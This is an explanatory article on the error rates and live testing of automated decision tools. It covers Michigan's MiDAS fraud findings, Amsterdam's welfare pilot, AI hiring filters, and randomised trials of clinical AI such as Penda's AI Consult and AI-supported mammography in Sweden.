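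According to the lawsuit *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, MiDAS sometimes spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month period. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks and then lost their job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including the weeks on benefits. The system then sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If they didn't reply within ten days, it could find them guilty of fraud.

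The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. Human involvement reduced the errors, but 44% of the findings in which staff played some part were still wrong.

People had to repay the benefits and pay a penalty of up to four times the amount. The state took money from their wages and tax refunds, and some went bankrupt. The state later refunded about $21 million and in 2022 agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action, but repayment can't fully undo a bankruptcy or several years of debt.

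The errors were also hard for the agency to notice. Each claimant saw only one error, while the agency collected money from every wrongful finding that nobody overturned. The same faulty rule could then produce thousands more errors. Missed fraud does take money from the fund that pays unemployed people, but 93% of these findings recovered no money the fund had lost to fraud.

### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

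Amsterdam tried to avoid such harm. Its Smart Check system scored applications for welfare benefits and flagged some for closer investigation, after which a person would decide. The system didn't use the applicant's nationality or gender, and the city consulted outside experts and welfare recipients while developing it. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described the results in a joint investigation in 2025.

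The first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The developers changed the weights of the training examples, and the difference largely disappeared in tests on past cases. The city then tried the new version on almost 1,600 new applications in 2023. The system now wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. It was also no better than the city's caseworkers at picking out applications that needed investigating, and it would have led to more investigations. The city dropped it that November.

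The adjustment had balanced errors in old cases, but the new applications were different. In a pilot of this size, groups may contain few wrongly flagged people, so the exact differences between groups are uncertain. Stopping was still sensible because the system had not delivered the benefit that was supposed to justify its risks.

A false positive did much less damage in Amsterdam than in Michigan. An investigation can be intrusive and stressful, but the applicant may still get the benefit. A missed case can hurt applicants as well as the city, because someone overpaid by mistake may have to repay the money later.

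### Rejecting people for jobs

Job applicants have less chance of discovering an error. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and says he was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 am, less than an hour after he had applied. Mobley sued Workday, claiming its screening tools discriminate. Workday denies this and says employers make the decisions.

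In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed the age-discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The judge did not decide whether the tools discriminate, so the case is not evidence of their error rate. But Workday told the court that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications during the period in question, so even one mistake per 1,000 rejections would mean 1.1 million mistakes.

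An employer who interviews an unsuitable applicant finds out quickly and loses a few hours. If the employer rejects a suitable applicant, it usually never discovers the mistake, because it never sees that person do the job. The applicant doesn't know why they were rejected either. If many employers use the same filter, one faulty rule can reject the same person repeatedly, whereas different human recruiters probably wouldn't all make the same mistake.

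### The case for precision

Some developers argue that a tool should raise only flags that are very likely to be right, even if it misses more cases. In the LWN discussion *Everyone insane or what?* (2026), one reader summarised advice from the makers of Coverity, a program that searches code for bugs. The makers aimed for fewer than 20% false reports and considered more than 30% clearly bad. They preferred fewer false reports to more bugs found, because users who saw a few stupid mistakes at the start would stop trusting the tool and ignore its correct reports too.

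The same reader argued that a human reviewer who raises a mistaken objection at least learns from the answer, while a false report from a tool is "pure loss". Others disagreed, and one replied that a mistaken comment from a language model can reveal confusing code that needs a better explanation. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't help a maintainer who has no time to read the comment.

Precision should come first when a flag does harm before anyone checks it, as in Michigan, or when the person who receives it can't easily challenge it. It should also come first when false flags take the sender almost no effort but use up other people's time, as at curl. The case for precision is stronger if something else is likely to catch what the system misses. Kernel developers can tolerate an AI reviewer that misses some bugs to avoid false flags, because people still review the code. They would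 have less reason to tolerate it if it replaced those people.

Organisations can also favour precision for the bad reason that people complain about false flags, while misses often stay hidden. A team that responds only to complaints will keep raising its threshold for flagging until it misses something serious.

### The case for recall

Gushchin asked kernel developers to imagine a tool that finds every bug but is wrong in 20% of its comments. For every 100 real bugs, it would make 25 false comments, which most teams would accept. Stoakes replied that Sashiko was nowhere near that good, though he didn't reject the idea itself. If Sashiko finds 53% of bugs and half of its comments are wrong, then for every 100 real bugs it misses 47 and makes 53 false comments. The choice between precision and recall therefore depends on how well existing tools perform.

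Recall should come first when a miss can cause severe or permanent harm and nobody else is likely to catch it, as with closed security alerts. But checking also has to be cheap and harmless, and there have to be enough people to do it. Checking is not always harmless. The needless tests that AI models recommended for anxious patients would cost money and could lead to further unnecessary treatment. In welfare, an investigation can delay a payment that someone needs for rent.

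If a positive means "suitable", a hiring filter needs high recall, because applicants who are wrongly rejected can't correct the mistake. But an employer with 1,000 applications and time for 20 interviews will turn away some suitable people whatever it does. It could still have a person read a random sample of the rejected applications to estimate how many suitable people the filter misses.

The two priorities can also apply to different steps of the same decision. Michigan could have used its flags to decide whom to phone, like the company that phoned customers before halting a shipment. At a precision of 7%, staff would have called about 14 people for each real case of fraud, and the other 13 could have explained their wages before the state took any money.

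## Testing a tool in live use

Michigan's unemployment agency learned how often its automated fraud findings were wrong only when it reviewed them afterwards. An organisation can find such errors sooner, and expose fewer people to them, by introducing a tool in stages. For the customer-message company, the stages could look like this:

| Stage | Who sees the flags | What it can show | What it can't show |
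|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Evaluators | Error rates on stored messages | Faults in the live system |
| Silent mode | Evaluators | Error rates on live messages | How staff respond |
| Limited release | A few staff | Practical problems and early reactions | Whether the tool improved results |
| Randomised comparison | Staff chosen at random | The effect of the tool and its users together | Rare harms and later changes |
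| Full use with monitoring | All staff | Changes over time | What would have happened without the tool |

The stages can overlap. If the company chooses at random which staff get the tool first, its limited release is also a randomised comparison.

### Silent mode

Hospitals can measure a tool's errors in silent mode, where staff can't see its flags. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) notes that they can also use silent mode to choose thresholds and check that the tool works with their other systems.

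*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model fault that an offline test had missed. The model uses ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys have a blockage that will need surgery.

| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random part of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
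| First silent trial, images converted | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Performance recovered once the team saved the new images as JPEGs. The new patients were also younger than the original ones, but giving the model each patient's age and which kidney the image showed barely helped.

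The team measured the 0.85 on the same patients it had studied to find the fault, so the second silent trial, on new patients, was a fairer test. About four in five flags in that trial would still have been wrong, because only 11% of the kidneys had a blockage.

Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found huge variation in how hospitals conduct silent trials and what they measure.

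### Limited release

Some problems appear only when people start using a tool's outputs. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes several at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no concerns. For moderate concerns it shows a yellow bell, which the clinician can ignore, and for serious ones a red pop-up, which the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

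In early testing, the tool raised too many red alerts about missing details of a patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Acknowledging one red alert could also trigger another check and another alert. After release, Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the number of simultaneous users had slowed the tool, and advice is much less useful once the patient has left for the pharmacy.

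A limited release can also show what people need before they will trust a tool. Brown, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, describe an alert that a Utah hospital ran an hour after a patient arrived. Clinicians were reluctant to accept alerts without a raised white blood cell count, so the hospital delayed the alert by half an hour so more results would be in. The delay hardly improved accuracy, but it did increase clinicians' trust in the alert.

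A before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that a tool caused a change. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) found that the average time to a first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes after two emergency departments introduced an alert, but other changes in care between 2021 and 2024 could explain the drop.

### The Swedish mammography trial

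A randomised trial deals with this problem by randomly choosing who gets the tool. Other changes then affect both groups about equally, and the result reflects how people use the tool's advice.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each scan in the group without AI. In the AI group, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and the software marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University.

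| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists using AI detected a larger share of cancers without raising more false alarms, and had less reading to do. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more). The trial narrowly met its main aim of showing that AI would not increase these cancers by 20% or more.

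The rise in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. By the published rates, screening with AI found about 340 cancers and missed about 82, while screening without it found about 260 and missed about 93. AI led to nearly 80 more detections but only about 11 fewer known misses. Random assignment should have given both groups similar numbers of cancers, so dozens probably remained undiscovered in the group without AI. Finding these early could save lives, but some may grow too slowly ever to cause harm, and the trial can't yet show how many.

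### A better tool or a lower threshold

Without AI, the radiologists could have found more cancers by recalling more women for further tests, but specificity would have fallen. A better system separates real cases from harmless ones more clearly, so it can miss fewer cases at the same false positive rate.

Brown and colleagues' data shows both kinds of change. Their alert ran for 15 months alongside an older method, in which the hospital's software prompted nurses to consider infection when a patient arrived with abnormal vital signs.

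| Method | Sepsis cases caught | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses' screen | 54.3% | 6.4 |
| Alert, threshold set to match the nurses' false alarms | 70.2% | 6.4 |
| Alert, threshold in use | 76.4% | 9.6 |
| Alert, lower threshold | 85.2% | 15.0 |

Replacing the nurses' screen with the alert at the matching threshold would have reduced misses by about a third with no extra false alarms. Lowering the alert's threshold from there to the one in use adds about 66 false alarms for each extra case caught, and lowering it again to the lowest one adds about 79 for each further case.

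The comparison somewhat favors the alert, which used information from the first 60 to 90 minutes of a visit, while the nurses judged patients on arrival. The nurses also caught 22 cases that the alert missed at the threshold in use, so the hospital had a reason to keep both.

### What AI Consult changed

Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from January to April 2025. The tool ran in silent mode for the other half, so Korom and colleagues could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. The study covered almost 40,000 visits, and independent physicians rated the notes from a random 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

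In the main period, from March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from roughly 57% to 49%.

Neither clearly improved during the first month. At that point, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians and told each one how their rate compared with others'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Penda had also made the tool faster and adjusted its alerts, so the coaching may not explain the whole drop.

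Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts. At first, 45% of their visits had a red alert on the first check of at least one part of the notes. That share fell to 35%, while the other group's stayed at 45–50%. Clinicians with the tool may have learned to give better care, or to write notes that didn't trigger red alerts.

The physicians' ratings have the same ambiguity, because the physicians judged care from the notes. Patient-reported outcomes did not differ significantly between the groups. After about a week, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13 minutes without it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

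### The later trial

A second trial at Penda measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. OpenAI supplied computing credits to Penda but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

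Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of other patients. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought a patient back, an unplanned transfer to more advanced care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

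Physicians in both studies rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes better when clinicians had AI Consult. Better notes may not lead to noticeably better health within two weeks, since many patients in primary care recover anyway.

Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. Physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 20% and rejected 23%. This trial gave them no extra incentive to follow the advice. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult already. If they had learned from it, the trial would underestimate the tool's benefit.

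### A trial in child protection

Randomised trials of such tools are less common outside medicine, but Grimon and Mills ran one in a US child protection agency (*Better Together?*, 2025). Teams of social workers had a few minutes to decide whether to investigate each report of possible abuse or neglect. For a random set of families, they could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child entering foster care within two years.

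Children whose families had a score available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the agency investigated about the same share of families. Workers investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who didn't. Hospital records were a good label because they didn't depend on whether the agency had investigated.

The social workers didn't simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that a score summarising the family's history let them pay more attention to recent changes. An offline test of how well the score predicted foster care could not have measured that benefit. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have alone, but this estimate relies on statistical modelling because the trial had no group in which the algorithm decided.

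### When people change during a trial

The same social workers handled families with and without scores, so they may have applied what they learned from the scores to both groups. That would make the tool's effect look smaller than it was. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of such tools dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use them.

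They separate the effect of first using a tool from the effect of getting used to it. Suppose the message company's staff would find none of the 100 weekly fault reports without the tool. In their first week with it, they act on 90% of the valid flags and deal with 81 reports. Three months later, they act on only 60% and deal with 54. The immediate effect is 81 reports, and habituation reduces it by 27, leaving an overall effect of 54. A one-week trial would overstate the lasting benefit by 50%.

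Wang and Baiocchi also define a "skilling effect", which is how people perform when they lose the tool compared with people who never had it. The effect is positive if the tool taught them something and negative if they came to depend on it.

One proposed way to measure all these effects is to give some people the tool throughout, others not at all, and the rest for only part of the study, with some starting late and others stopping early. This design needs more participants than a simple two-group comparison to estimate the overall effect equally well. The extra participants are justified when a company expects alert fatigue or plans to use the tool for years.

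### Monitoring after release

A tool can get worse after a successful trial even if nobody changes it, for example when customers start writing about a new product or experienced staff leave. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched for peer-reviewed research on how medical AI performs after development and found only 18 studies, only some of which monitored a tool in live use.

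The company can track several things without labelling any messages:

| Signal | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Share of messages flagged, and the spread of scores | The messages or the base rate have changed |
| Message length, language, file type and missing fields | The inputs have changed |
| Response time and failed requests | There is a technical fault |
| Share of flags that staff act on, and how quickly | Staff trust the tool more or less, or its precision has changed |

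These signals can show that something has changed, but often not whether it matters. Suppose the company fixes a common charger fault, and the share of messages that report a fault falls from 1% to 0.5%. The tool still has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, but its precision falls from 15.4% to 8.3%. Two real faults in the tool would produce the same precision:

| In a week of 10,000 messages | Before | Base rate halves | Sensitivity halves | Specificity falls to 90% |
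|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real reports | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| True flags | 90 | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| False flags | 495 | 498 | 495 | 990 |
| Misses | 10 | 5 | 55 | 10 |
| Precision | 15.4% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

A fall in specificity is easy to notice because the number of flags almost doubles. But staff can't tell from the flags alone whether customers have fewer dangerous chargers or the tool has started to miss half of the reports, so they have to look at unflagged messages. If they check 500 of these at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missed report when the tool is missing 55, and about a 23% chance when it is missing five.

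The company may need a new threshold if real reports become rarer, even if the tool works as well as before. In the earlier cost example, about 1% of the lowest-scoring group of flags were real, just enough to justify a $5 check. With half as many real reports, only about 0.5% would be real, so the company should stop raising those flags. If a false flag cost $60, the same drop in real reports would take the tool from gaining $15,300 a week to losing $7,350 unless the company raised the threshold.

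Monthly results also vary by chance. Brown and colleagues' alert caught 64% of sepsis cases in one month and 89% in another. The hospital had only about 23 cases a month, so chance alone could produce a range that wide.

El Arab and colleagues conclude that monitoring is more useful when it leads to a defined response. The company could decide before release to return the tool to offline testing and silent mode whenever there is a new model version or a new source of messages. If the share of messages flagged is unusual for several weeks, the company should check both flagged and unflagged messages. If the tool misses more reports than the company agreed to accept, or costs more than it saves even at the best threshold, the company should withdraw it. Staff will then need another way to find urgent reports, so they have to keep practising it while the tool is in use.

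### Objections to live trials

Because randomised trials are expensive, *AI as an intervention* recommends using silent trials and past data first, so that only promising tools reach a randomised trial. An organisation that already plans a gradual release can assign early access at random, as Penda did, but it still has to pay to measure the results.

Trials can also delay a useful tool. The first women joined the mammography trial in April 2021, and the full results appeared in January 2026. Much of that delay was unavoidable because researchers had to wait for cancers to appear between screenings. A trial can be short when results come quickly and there are many cases. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a trial at the Chinese company Alibaba of an AI system that handles customer chats under human supervision. The trial lasted 17 days and covered 647 workers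 and 680,676 chats, and Alibaba gave the system to all its workers the next day. A trial that short may miss changes in how workers respond to a tool as they get used to it.

The ethical objection is hardest to answer when a silent tool detects a danger. In Penda's first study, a young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who didn't have AI Consult. The tool had silently raised several red alerts, which might have prevented the death if the clinician had seen them. But clinicians who had the tool might not see its warnings either. An infant in their group also died after several red alerts, at a time when the software didn't display them reliably.

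Before a trial, nobody knows whether a tool's useful warnings outweigh the harm from its mistakes and distractions, so withholding it and giving it to everyone both carry risk. An independent board can limit the danger to patients in both the group with the tool and the group without it. The board for Penda's second trial reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. Evaluators could also agree in advance to tell clinicians about the most serious silent alerts, though this would make the comparison between the groups less clean.

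Finally, developers may replace a model before its trial ends. Agweyu and colleagues tested a 2025 version of GPT-4o and call their result a "temporal benchmark", since newer models are likely to do better. Testing each new version on past cases and then in silent mode can show whether its error rates have improved. Findings about people, such as clinicians ignoring good advice, probably stay valid longer than findings about error rates, but they can also become outdated, for example if clinicians trust a new model more because it raises fewer false alarms. To measure the effect of each new version without starting another trial, a company could keep a small, randomly chosen group of staff working without the tool.
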